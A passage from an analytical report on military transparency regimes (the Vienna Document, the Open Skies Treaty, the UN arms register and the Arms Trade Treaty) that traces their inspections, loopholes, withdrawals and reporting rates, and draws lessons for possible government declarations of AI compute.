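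The record of the large exporters is also better than the examples of missing aircraft might suggest. The 20 largest have all published export data, and UNIDIR points out that only a handful of them did so thirty years earlier. But a state among the 20 can still submit an incomplete report, as the United States did when it left out all 50 of those F-35s.

A government also learns little from good coverage of exports about what a neighbour is building for itself. Russia had reported to the Register for every year since 1992. In mid-2022, months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it submitted its report for 2021, which covered its arms exports and imports but not the weapons its own factories had delivered to its army.

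## The Vienna Document: military data exchange in Europe

European governments have promised each other much of the information that states are only invited to give the Register. Under the Vienna Document, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) tell one another every year what forces they keep in Europe, where those forces are based and how many heavy weapons they have. The count includes both imported weapons and those made at home. The OSCE's members include Russia, the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states.

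The Vienna Document grew out of a fear of surprise attack. The Helsinki Final Act required early notice of exercises involving 25,000 or more military personnel, according to the OSCE's account of the document's origins. The Stockholm Document lowered that threshold to 13,000. The Vienna Document followed in 1990, and states have updated it four times, most recently in 2011, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). The 2011 version, which still applies, sets no limit on how many weapons a state may own.

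### What states send each other

The main exchange takes place each December. By the 15th, every state sends the others a description of its land and air forces as they will stand on 1 January. The description follows the chain of command from the top down to individual brigades and regiments, and for each unit it gives:

- the unit's name and the headquarters above it
- its normal peacetime location, with coordinates
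- its authorised peacetime strength in personnel
- its major weapons by type and number, including tanks, other armoured vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters

States also send technical data and photographs when they bring in a new type of weapon, and say which major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year. A separate chapter of the document covers defence budgets and longer-term plans for the size and equipment of the armed forces. States send this information later, after approving their national budgets.

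This is far more detailed than anything in the Register. A state might give the UN a single national total for tanks, but its Vienna Document entry would show which brigade has them and in which town the brigade is based, so a neighbour could see tanks moving closer to the border from one year to the next. The exchange leaves out warships, though, and its personnel figures are authorised strengths, so a half-empty brigade looks the same as a full one.

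States send the data to each other and do not have to publish it. A state can therefore withhold its data from one rival while reporting to everyone else, which is impossible with a public register.

The Vienna Document covers Europe as far east as the Urals, Central Asia, and the adjoining sea and airspace. The United States and Canada report only the forces they station in Europe. Russia reports nothing based east of the Urals. In the war against Ukraine, it has made massive use of equipment it had stored or stationed there (Graef, 2025, *From crisis to strategy*). Even a complete and honest Russian declaration in December 2021 would have left that equipment out. The same governments also exchange information on their forces worldwide through the Global Exchange of Military Information, but that arrangement gives them no right to inspect.

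Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* argues that states inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on the document for confidence-building measures on military AI. If they borrowed its geographic zone for declarations of compute, they would repeat its largest omission by leaving out whatever lies outside the zone. The omission would be worse for compute, because an army can use a data centre on another continent within a second, whereas tanks take weeks to cross the Urals by rail. Declarations would therefore have to cover the compute a government controls, wherever the machines are.

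### Inspections and evaluation visits

States can check each other's declarations in two ways. The 2011 text sets these limits:

| | Inspection | Evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether a large exercise is under way in a chosen area | Whether one unit matches its entry in the annual data |
| Visits a state must accept each year | 3 | 1 for every 60 units it declares, up to 15 |
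| Visits it must accept from any one state | 1 | One fifth of its quota |
| Length | Up to 48 hours | Up to 12 hours |

Between 1992 and 2012, states carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. This is a lot of access compared with the Register, which has no inspectors, but it covers little of any one army. A state that declares 600 units must accept ten evaluation visits a year, so outsiders see fewer than 2 per cent of its units. These spot checks would carry some risk each year of exposing a state that invented a brigade, but they would probably miss understated tank numbers in a few units.

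The inspection quota is even tighter. A state has to accept no more than three inspections per calendar year, and inspections by allies count towards the limit as well as those by rivals. Once the quota is used up, the state may refuse all further inspections until January. A government planning a military activity for the autumn could therefore hope that other states had already used up its quota.

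Graef thinks the inspecting states also grew lax. He writes that in the calmer years after the Cold War, inspections became "a fair-weather instrument" for some governments, which assumed the host's good faith instead of testing it. If he is right, the average of 90 inspections a year overstates how much real checking went on.

### Exercises just below the threshold

The most important rules for early warning concern exercises. A state must notify the others at least 42 days before an exercise involving 9,000 troops or more, and invite observers to one involving 13,000 or more. Certain numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns also trigger these duties. The rules apply to a single activity under a single operational command, and the host state is responsible for the notification.

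Exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops are exempt from advance notice, which would spoil the test. The state only has to notify the other states when the exercise starts, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

NATO governments accused Russia of using these rules to hold very large exercises that nobody observed. They pointed out that Russia often split a large exercise into parts with fewer than 13,000 troops each, and called some of them regular and others "snap" exercises (Rosa-Hernández, 2023, *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*). Russia replied that the snap exercises were genuine tests of readiness. Snap exercises do serve that purpose, and other armies hold them too, but this does not explain why so many of Russia's coincided with a large planned exercise nearby.

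Declared troop numbers could differ widely from other governments' estimates. For Zapad 2017, a joint exercise that Russia and Belarus held in September of that year, Belarus's defence ministry announced 12,700 troops, just 300 short of the threshold for observers. About 10,200 of them were to exercise in Belarus and the rest in Russia. A week before the exercise began, Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said more than 100,000 troops would take part, about eight times the declared number.

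Her figure was a forecast, and she did not explain how German officials had reached it. It presumably included manoeuvres that Russian forces were holding at the same time under other names, which Russia did not count as part of Zapad. If so, both figures could be roughly right, because they cover different sets of manoeuvres. But even if the true total was only half her estimate, it was about four times what the two governments had declared. By their own figures, Belarus had to give notice of its part of the exercise, but the Russian part was too small to require notice. Neither government had to admit observers, though Belarus invited some voluntarily.

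NATO countries have also benefited from the wording. Graef notes that many NATO exercises now run across several countries at once, so the part in any one country often stays below the thresholds even when the whole exercise is much larger. France began one multinational exercise, Orion 23, in February 2023. Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's delegation in Vienna, called it the largest of its kind in decades. Rosa-Hernández reports that he complained that Russia had heard about it from the press.

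The thresholds were also too high for much of the period after the Cold War. Armies had shrunk and were training for missions abroad, so few exercises came near 9,000 troops. Graef finds that most notifications since 2005 have been voluntary or made under a 2012 decision by the OSCE states, which requires a state with no exercise above the threshold to notify the others of one major exercise below it. This kept some information flowing, although the state can choose which exercise to report.

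A threshold for declaring AI compute would encourage the same behaviour. Suppose governments agreed to declare every state-owned site with more than 10,000 AI chips. A defence ministry could put 9,500 chips in each of four buildings and connect them with fast links without having to declare any of them. A rule requiring each government to declare its total would be harder to evade, though officials would have to agree on which agencies and contractors to count.

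### The failed updates

Governments had known about these weaknesses for years before the exchange broke down. The OSCE normally updates the document every five years, so new versions were due in 2016 and 2021. Neither appeared, because any change needs the agreement of all 57 states. According to Graef, delegations have proposed more than 100 amendments since 2011 and adopted only four minor ones. Several of the failed proposals would have lowered the exercise thresholds.

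The most serious attempt to update the Vienna Document came in 2019, when Germany and 33 other states proposed a package of changes. All the NATO members supported it, along with Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine. Russia "categorically rejected" it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office.

According to Rosa-Hernández, Russia had refused since 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, to discuss updating the Vienna Document unless NATO stopped building up its forces in the east and ended what Moscow called a policy of containment. Russia lost little by waiting, since the existing rules already let it keep observers away from its largest exercises. When changes to a transparency regime require consensus, the state that gains most from a loophole can keep it open indefinitely.

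### How Russia stopped taking part

In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine. Ukraine used a procedure in the Vienna Document that lets a worried state ask another to explain unusual military activity. Russia refused to answer and said it had no obligation to do so, but it still accepted a Swiss inspection in Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions near the Ukrainian border.

In January 2022, as troops massed again, Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. Latvia asked to inspect the Russian side to find out whether the exercise was large enough to require notification. Russia declined, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. Latvia's defence ministry replied that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from running a massive programme of manoeuvres. Russia then announced that it would no longer host inspections or evaluation visits.

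A Russian ambassador said the exercise in Belarus was below the notification limit of 9,000 troops, according to the article *Vienna Document*. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said in early February that he expected 30,000 Russian combat troops there. Ukraine called an emergency meeting under the Vienna Document on 15 February, and Russia invaded nine days later, partly from Belarus.

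The document was not designed to prevent the invasion and did not do so, but Rosa-Hernández argues that it made it easier for Ukraine and NATO states to call out the build-up in public. When a government that has accepted inspections for three decades refuses them while gathering an army on a border, the refusal is also a warning to its neighbours, although it does not show what will happen next.

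Russia refused the visits in January 2022 and the annual data exchange a year later. On 16 January 2023 Gavrilov wrote to the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body for military matters, that Russia would not supply information on its forces for 2023, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). Russia confirmed this publicly on 6 March. Accounts that date the letter to January 2022 must be a year too early, because Gavrilov complained in it that Ukraine had refused to join the exchange for 2023.

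Even then, Gavrilov's delegation said that Russia was not renouncing the document and that its next steps would depend on what others did. Russia acted similarly with the Register, praising the regime in the General Assembly while its own report was missing. A state that stops complying without formally leaving keeps its seat, its veto over any update and, at least for a time, access to other states' data. Rosa-Hernández notes that Western countries were still sending Russia their figures in early 2023. She adds that even if Russia left the document, its ally Belarus could pass the information on.

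### The end of the treaty on conventional forces

A stronger agreement, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, failed in the same year. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed it in 1990. It was legally binding and limited the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that its parties could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty had its own data exchange and inspections to support these limits.

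Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007. For the next fourteen years, the Vienna Document was one of the few remaining ways for other governments to get official figures on Russian land forces and check them on the ground. In May 2023, President Putin signed a law to withdraw from the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November. NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend their participation. Belarus suspended its participation in May 2024, Graef reports. The treaty still formally exists, but the states whose armies it was meant to limit no longer apply it to each other.

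The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was legally binding, but Russia stopped observing it fifteen years before it stopped observing the Vienna Document, which was only politically binding. One plausible reason is that the treaty capped the forces Russia could deploy, whereas Russia only had to report them under the Vienna Document. Russia had also left the Open Skies Treaty, so by the end of 2023 other states had no agreed means of inspecting or overflying its conventional forces.

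### Russia's reasons and the replies

The OSCE responds to a missed deadline mainly by writing to the state concerned. In May 2025 Estonia, which then chaired the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, sent Russia three letters asking why it had supplied no data for 2024 on its defence planning, its worldwide forces and its compliance with a code of conduct. Kravchenko (2025), a member of the Russian delegation, replied in *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, a statement to the forum on 11 June.

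He gave two reasons. The first was that sending data to states that were not meeting their own commitments would upset the balance of rights and obligations. The second was that Russia's opponents had repeatedly passed information about Russian military and civilian sites to a "third party", by which he clearly meant Ukraine, which had used it for what he called terrorist strikes.

To support the first reason, Kravchenko said that Czechia and Ukraine had sent Russia no calendar of their planned exercises. He added that twelve states, including the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, had been late in notifying Russia of their evaluation quotas, and that Estonia, the Netherlands, France, Germany and Czechia had not invited Russia to exercises or a conference. Ukraine, he said, had broken about 20 provisions of the document eleven years earlier and had later completely refused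 to send its annual data.

Some of this is probably true. The Forum's chairs have acknowledged that some states no longer send their data to everyone. But notifying late is much less serious than withholding all data on an army. The timing also weakens Russia's case, because it stopped inspections in January 2022, before the invasion that led other states to cut it off, and the reason it gave then was the pandemic. The complaint about Ukraine is also less clear than Kravchenko made it sound. Gavrilov wrote in January 2023 that Ukraine had refused to take part that year, but in a count the following month, the Arms Control Association in Washington included Ukraine among the states that had reported late. Ukraine may have changed its mind, or it may have reported to everyone except Russia.

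The fear of targeting is more plausible, and it applies to both sides. The annual data includes coordinates for unit headquarters, which no army wants to give an enemy in wartime. Ukraine has the stronger motive to withhold them because Russia and Belarus both receive the data. Satellites can find most barracks anyway, so the added danger may be small, but a defence ministry at war has little to gain by taking the risk.

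Western governments have mostly rejected the premise of Russia's argument without answering its details. The German Federal Foreign Office says that Russia abandoned the document after starting an illegal war, but does not address the complaints about late notifications. Most NATO and EU members have declined to discuss military confidence-building with Russia and Belarus during the war. According to Graef, they argue that talks would normalise Russia's violations and weaken Ukraine. Their policy of "no business as usual" also rules out inspections in Russia or Belarus.

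That policy has a drawback. After a more recent exercise in Belarus, Belarusian diplomats told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the countries that regularly voiced concern about military activity there had not used their right to inspect it. The complaint is self-serving, and an inspection might have shown little. But by not requesting one, Western states lost a chance to find out whether Belarus was serious when it said in 2022 that it would resume verification visits.

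The two sides also disagree about whether verification can work between enemies. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said in August 2022 that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". The OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace*, written for a security conference in June 2026, argues that verified transparency "does not require trust to begin". The Cold War supports the OSCE's view, since the Soviet Union accepted inspections at Stockholm while it still regarded NATO as an adversary. But the two alliances were not fighting each other, and Soviet leaders wanted an agreement. Shoigu's objection would apply at least as strongly to data centres, where inspectors might learn about the chips, software and customers as well as the number of machines.

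### Who still takes part

The best public count is from February 2023, when 50 of the 57 states (88 per cent) had supplied their data for that year, according to European Pravda, citing the Arms Control Association. That participation rate is about twice the Register's in its best recent year. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine were late.

The promise to report and the letters that follow a missed deadline probably explain part of that difference. But most OSCE states belong to NATO or the European Union and have well-staffed defence ministries, so they would probably have reported anyway. The rate also gives Russia's absence the same weight as any other state's, although other governments had more reason to want data on Russia's army than on any other in the zone.

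There are no comparable figures for later years. The OSCE's *Letter from the Chairperson of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2024) reported that the exchange "remained at a high rate", although some states still sent nothing or did not send their data to everyone. A year later, the forum's chair used almost the same words in a letter in the OSCE's *Thirty-Second Meeting of the Ministerial Council* (2025). Neither letter gives a number or names the states. Both date from the first two days of December, before that month's deadline, so the 2025 letter describes the exchange of December 2024.

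Russia and Ukraine were both missing from the December 2024 exchange. Graef wrote in March 2025 that both had stopped taking part, and Kravchenko confirmed Russia's refusal in June. The German Federal Foreign Office said that Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only to a limited extent because of the conflict between them, but did not say whether they still send annual data. The other states appear to have continued exchanging data, though some do not send theirs to Russia.

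Less information is available about the December 2025 exchange. On 4 December, the German Federal Foreign Office still described Russia's retreat as permanent, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has given any public sign of returning since. All 57 OSCE states agreed to hold the organisation's annual security conference in June 2026, but they did not produce the update to the Vienna Document due that year. The next exchange is due on 15 December 2026.

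## The Open Skies Treaty: observation flights and two withdrawals

The Open Skies Treaty requires members to let other members fly over their territory and photograph what is there, but not to declare anything about their forces. It is legally binding, unlike the Register and the Vienna Document, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

President Eisenhower proposed observation flights in 1955, but Moscow rejected them as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021). President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. Twenty states had to ratify it first, including every state that would have to accept eight or more flights a year, according to *Treaty on Open Skies*, a summary by the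 American non-profit NTI. The United States ratified in December 1993, but Russia and Belarus did so only in November 2001, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Open Skies* shows. This condition meant that no state had to open its airspace before Russia did, but states that had ratified early, such as the United States, waited eight years. The treaty had no similar condition for withdrawals, so it stayed in force for the remaining members when the United States and Russia left.

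### How a flight works

Suppose that Canada wanted to photograph army bases in western Russia while Russia was still a member. The Arms Control Association describes these steps:

1. Canada notifies Russia at least 72 hours before its crew arrives.
2. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and to say whether Canada may use its own aircraft or must use a Russian one.
3. Canada submits a flight plan at least 24 hours before the flight. The route may pass over any part of Russia.
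4. Russia has four hours to review the plan, and may request changes only for flight safety or logistical reasons. If the two sides have not agreed within eight hours of receiving the plan, the flight can be cancelled.
5. The crew completes its mission within 96 hours of arriving, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

Russia would know three days ahead that an observation crew was coming, but might learn the route only a day before take-off. A day is long enough to drive some tanks into a shed, but probably not to hide a large force.

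The treaty permits still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and imaging radar. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that crews were using only the cameras in 2021. Before an aircraft can take part, other members check that its sensors do not exceed the agreed resolution. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the limit as 30 centimetres, which means roughly that the pictures cannot show anything smaller. That is enough to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles. Pictures of a data centre would show the building and its cooling equipment but not the chips inside.

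Officers from the observing and the observed state fly in the same aircraft. Two Hamburg researchers quoted in The Moscow Times (2021) called this the treaty's unique feature. Sharing the aircraft lets the host check that the crew keeps to the route, and it brings together officers who might otherwise never meet. Such flights crossed even the most sensitive airspace. On 9 August 2017, a Russian Tupolev flew low over Washington on a scheduled mission, according to Flightradar24's *Recent Interest* (2017).

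After the flight, the host gets a copy of all the images. Every other member receives a report on the mission and may buy the images, so a small state with no observation aircraft can study pictures that a larger one took. The host would also find it hard to call the images fake, because its own officers were on board and it has the same images.

### Quotas and the number of flights

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may carry out. The active quota can't exceed the passive one, so a state that wants to carry out more flights than this limit allows has to accept more flights over its own territory.

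The passive quotas loosely follow the size of each country. The United States had to accept 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus as a group. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom each had to accept 12, Spain 4 and Portugal 2. No state may use more than half of another's passive quota, so the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus. Several states can share a flight, which counts once against the host's passive quota and once against each observer's active quota.

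Members often flew less than they could. The United States made only 13 flights in 2009, 12 of them over Russia. NTI counts 100 flights by all members in 2009, 95 in 2011, 100 in 2012 and 97 in 2013. The cumulative total passed 500 in August 2008, 1,000 in August 2013 and 1,500 by the end of 2019. At its busiest, the treaty therefore led to about as many flights a year as the Vienna Document did inspections, and a single flight could cover far more ground.

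Every year, members agree on the distribution of flights in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which meets in Vienna. The commission also handles complaints about compliance and decides by consensus, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. A state accused of breaking the treaty can therefore block any decision against it.

### Disputes over closed airspace

No member may declare any part of its territory off limits. A host can restrict or change a flight only for weather or safety reasons, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The treaty also forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border with a country that is not a member.

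Russia used the border rule to close a strip of its own territory next to Georgia. After its war with Georgia in 2008, it recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Russia argued that observers had to stay 10 kilometres from their borders because neither had joined the treaty, and in 2010 it banned flights within that distance. The United States and other members maintained that the two regions still belonged to Georgia, a treaty member, which would leave the ban without a basis. The strip was small, but accepting Russia's reading would have meant treating the regions as independent. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. Russia offered in 2018 to open the strip if Georgia let its aircraft back in, but the two countries had reached no agreement by the end of 2020.

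The dispute over Kaliningrad was more clearly military. Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of the country. In 2014 Russia limited each flight over the region to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish flight that year had endangered civil aviation. The region is only about 200 kilometres across, but an aircraft photographs one strip at a time, so a thorough survey requires many passes. Other members said the limit broke the treaty.

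In 2019 Russia refused to let a joint Canadian and American flight pass over a military exercise, again citing safety. Russia said the United States had turned down another slot, but that slot would have been of little use to the observers if it came after the exercise.

A host country can easily cite safety to refuse a flight, because it controls its own air traffic and observers can seldom prove that the danger was invented. Any arrangement for visits to data centres would need a similar exception, for example for fire risks or secret work, and governments could misuse it in the same way.

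The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Russia refused flights over Chechnya and restricted the altitude of flights over Moscow. NTI reports that in February 2016 Türkiye, a NATO member, also refused a Russian flight along the Syrian border and over airfields where NATO warplanes were based.

In 2017 the United States responded to the Kaliningrad limit by restricting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet has its headquarters, and stopping Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. Russia then barred American aircraft from starting flights at three of its bases. Both governments were making the flights less useful, though each could describe its latest step as a response to the other's.

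Treaty members also argued about cameras. A country that wants to use new equipment has to demonstrate it to the other members and get their unanimous approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). In 2018 the United States blocked Russia's new digital cameras, then reversed itself later that year. Some members of Congress had warned in 2016 that such cameras would help Russia spy. But the new cameras had to keep to the same resolution limit as the old ones, and every treaty member could buy the pictures.

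None of the treaty's 34 members made a regular flight in 2018. The Congressional Research Service links this to the American objection to Russia's cameras, whereas Davis says the dispute between Georgia and Russia prevented agreement on the year's quotas. Davis's explanation fits better, because an objection to Russian cameras would not have stopped Sweden or Canada from flying. If a compute regime needed unanimous approval each year to continue, a dispute between two members could likewise halt it for all of them.

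### The American exit

From 2005 to 2017, the public versions of the US State Department's annual compliance reports criticised Russia but did not formally find it "in violation". The 2018 report did, and Davis notes that it was the first drafted entirely under President Trump. By then the Georgian corridor had been in place for eight years and the Kaliningrad limit for four, so the new finding was due more to a change in US policy than to new Russian behaviour.

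Russia eased the Kaliningrad limit at least once before the United States left, letting Estonia, Lithuania and the United States make a joint flight of 505 kilometres there in February 2020. Davis suggests that Russia may have timed this to influence the American debate. On 21 May, Trump said that Russia had not kept to the treaty and "until they adhere we will pull out", according to Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies*. The United States gave formal notice the next day and left on 22 November 2020, after the required six months. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had said the country might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance.

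Most of the allies agreed with the American complaint about Russia's breaches but did not support withdrawing. NATO's secretary general blamed Russia's restrictions for undermining the treaty. Ten NATO members and two partner countries shared the American concerns but regretted the decision, and said they would go on applying the treaty. No other member thought Russia's breaches were serious enough to endanger the treaty.

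The US exit made little sense as a way to pressure Russia. Russia's restrictions had closed a few sensitive areas, but by leaving, the United States gave up its right to fly over any of Russia. Russia denied breaking the treaty and made no concessions during the notice period. The White House may have cared less about changing Russia's conduct than about leaving an agreement it did not value. It had already pulled out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

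The exit also proved hard to reverse. By giving notice in May, the administration ensured that the United States would be out by the end of November, whoever won that month's election. It ignored a law requiring it to inform Congress first. Joe Biden had condemned the decision as a candidate, but as president he would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate to rejoin. In March 2021 his State Department told allies that returning to a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the wrong message. The US Air Force retired its two observation aircraft that spring, and on 27 May the Biden administration informed Russia that the United States would not return.

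### Whether satellites made the flights redundant

American critics of the treaty also argued that satellites had made the flights unnecessary. In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended delaying an upgrade of the observation aircraft because satellite images were so easy to get. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellites offered images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than the treaty allowed. The American aircraft were also old and would have been expensive to replace.

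This argument is strong if the only question is what the United States could learn about Russia. But it is hard to reconcile with the warnings about Russian espionage, because if satellites could replace the flights, Russia should have gained little from flying over the United States. Both objections can be right only if Russia's satellites were much worse than America's, and the critics would have had to show that.

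The argument is weaker for the other members. Most had no reconnaissance satellites, or very limited access to them. Satellites also follow fixed orbits and cloud often blocks their view, whereas an aircraft's crew can choose its route and, within limits, its timing. Davis writes that the flights gave small and medium-sized European states an independent source of intelligence. These states could buy commercial satellite images instead, but they would then depend on a company and the government that licenses it.

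The flights also produced images that governments could show each other. A state may keep its best satellite pictures secret to avoid revealing how good its satellites are, but treaty images were unclassified, and all 34 members could acquire them, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. If Poland and Russia disagreed about what was at a base, they could look at the same photograph.

A flight can also send a political message that a satellite pass would not. After Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels in the Black Sea in late 2018, the United States and several other members made a special flight over Ukraine on 6 December. The American government said publicly that the flight was meant to show Russia its commitment to Ukraine. NTI reports that the crew probably did not go near the contested areas, so the flight may have revealed very little.

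The United States therefore gave up something that was worth less to it than to its allies. This is a general weakness of transparency regimes, because the states with the best intelligence need them least, but those states' membership matters most to everyone else. The same could happen with compute. A government that can already estimate its rivals' data centres from satellite images and chip sales would gain little from their declarations, while governments that cannot would gain a lot.

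### The Russian exit

After the American exit, the remaining NATO members would still be able to fly over Russia, and nothing would physically stop them from passing their images to Washington. Russia would no longer be able to fly over the United States. On 12 November 2020, ten days before the exit took effect, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov asked the other members to guarantee in writing that they would not give the United States data from flights over Russia, and that they would not close any of their territory to Russian flights, even where there were American bases.

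Russia had a reasonable case. It had agreed to let the United States photograph its territory in return for photographing American territory, and now the United States could get images of Russia from its allies without being photographed itself. Davis describes such sharing as unauthorised, which suggests that the rules already forbade it, but Russia had no way to check whether the allies were following them.

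But the loss would have been limited, because American satellites could already photograph Russia and Washington would have learned little from leaked images with a resolution of 30 centimetres. Russia also had something to gain by staying. In May 2020, 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers had warned that Russia would still be able to observe American forces in Europe after the United States could no longer observe Russia under the treaty. In October that year, members agreed that Russia could redirect its flights over the United States to Europe.

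Russia's conduct over the next few weeks casts doubt on whether it expected to get the guarantees. It stopped making flights and introduced quarantine rules for foreign crews that, according to Graef, made visits on the treaty's timetable almost impossible. On 11 December it sent the commission a draft decision, which members were due to discuss on 25 January. President Putin said on 17 December that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and pass everything on to the Americans. Five days later, Russia said it would start to withdraw unless members accepted the draft in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the commission.

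Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it would begin the withdrawal procedure, but for months its officials said they might reconsider if the United States clearly signalled that it would return. Parliament's lower house approved the withdrawal on 19 May, but Putin signed the law only on 7 June, after Washington had said it would not return. The Kremlin said the American exit had upset the balance of interests among members (Rammer 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). This was probably closer to the real reason than the fear of leaks, though Russia also refused to support any special procedure to ease an American return.

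Russia gave formal notice on 18 June 2021, left on 18 December and invaded Ukraine ten weeks later. The exit itself did little to reduce observers' warning of the invasion, because quarantine rules had already hampered flights over Russia for a year. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up, which supports the American argument that the flights were redundant. But neighbouring states could no longer request a flight over the area and see whether Russia would refuse.

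Russia needed six months and a vote in parliament to leave the treaty, whereas it just stopped sending data under the Vienna Document. The treaty's legal force slowed the exit and gave other members time to respond, but they could not prevent it. Legal force also did not guarantee access in the meantime, as the quarantine rules showed.

Leaks would be a problem in any compute regime that shared declarations only among its members. If China took part and the United States did not, Chinese officials would assume that American allies were passing on China's figures. If both took part and one later left, the one that stayed would suspect the other's allies of the same. Public declarations would leave nothing to leak, but governments would put less in them.

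### Who still flies, and over whom

Thirty-two states remain in the treaty, according to the OSCE, and the entries in the Dutch Treaty Database add up to the same total. NTI lists 33, which was correct only between the US and Russian withdrawals. Belarus is among the 32, although Russia's foreign ministry said in 2021 that Belarus would leave too.

At first it was unclear whether the remaining members would keep flying. Almost a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had gone over Russia and Belarus. Members failed to agree on quotas for 2022 by the end of 2021, partly because some had applied to fly over Russia even though it was about to leave. Aircraft were also scarce. Only eight members had one with certified sensors, and one of the eight, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others.

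Flights have continued, but most of those with German participation are now over allied territory. The German government's annual arms control report, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026), lists 12 observation and training flights in which Germany took part in 2025. Eight were over NATO members, two over Georgia and two over Bosnia and Herzegovina, with none over Belarus or Ukraine. Germany led eight of the 12 and also lent its aircraft to other treaty members. The total for all 32 treaty members may be higher, since the report lists only flights with German participation.

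Germany made seven of the eight flights over NATO territory, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is not in NATO, made the other. Graef wrote in his account of Russia's exit that NATO members did not fly over each other, so the seven German flights over allies are a clear change. They can reveal little that the governments could not learn by asking. Their main use is probably to keep crews and procedures ready. The German government gives that reason for the inspections allies still conduct among themselves under the suspended Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

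Apart from Ukraine, which is at war, Belarus is the only remaining member that NATO governments have a strong military reason to watch. It used to fly with Russia's aircraft, and the two countries had designated entry points and airfields only in Russia. At the treaty's review conference in October 2025, the Belarusian diplomat Vasily Pavlov said that his country had no observation aircraft, airfield facilities or trained staff of its own. BelTA's *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency, adds that Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about leasing an aircraft. They replied that they could not discuss it in the current military and political circumstances. As with the Vienna Document, Belarus has not had to prove that it would accept observers, because Western governments refuse to deal with it.

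Pavlov also said that the two exits had reduced the treaty's area by 80 per cent. That is too high, because Canada is still a member. The treaty lost about 60 per cent of its land area, but that included all of Russia, the country that most of the other members had wanted to observe. Pavlov said Belarus was staying to preserve the wider system of arms agreements, and not for any added value to its own national interests.

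## Comparison cases: the Arms Trade Treaty, military spending reports and biological weapons returns

The Arms Trade Treaty is a better test than Open Skies of whether a legal duty makes states report more often or more fully. It obliges its parties to report each year on much the same transfers that states report voluntarily to the Register, while Open Skies required its members to accept flights rather than file reports. Two other instruments help to separate the effect of a legal duty from the effect of a wider treaty. Governments report their military spending to the UN voluntarily and outside any wider agreement, whereas members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to exchange yearly returns as part of a treaty that bans those weapons.

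### Mandatory reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

The reporting duty in Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty includes small arms, which are optional in the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The treaty sets no penalty for a missing report.

Stohl and Bramlett found that 72 of the 113 states that owed an Arms Trade Treaty report for 2024 had sent one by 5 October 2025, four months after the deadline. Of these, 22 had sent private reports, which only the secretariat and the other parties may read. Of the 50 that reported publicly, 15 indicated they had withheld information.

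| Reports for 2024, at 5 October 2025 | States | Share of the 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Owed a report | 113 | 100% |
| Submitted one | 72 | 64% |
| Submitted it publicly | 50 | 44% |
| Submitted it publicly and declared no withholding | 35 | 31% |

Fewer than a third of the states legally required to report had therefore filed a public report with no declared gap, and even that figure overstates how many reports were complete. Canada, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of the 35 states counted, used the Register's form, which has no box for declaring an omission. Iceland, also among the 35, gave only the number of items it had exported and imported and named no trading partner, as in all its previous reports.

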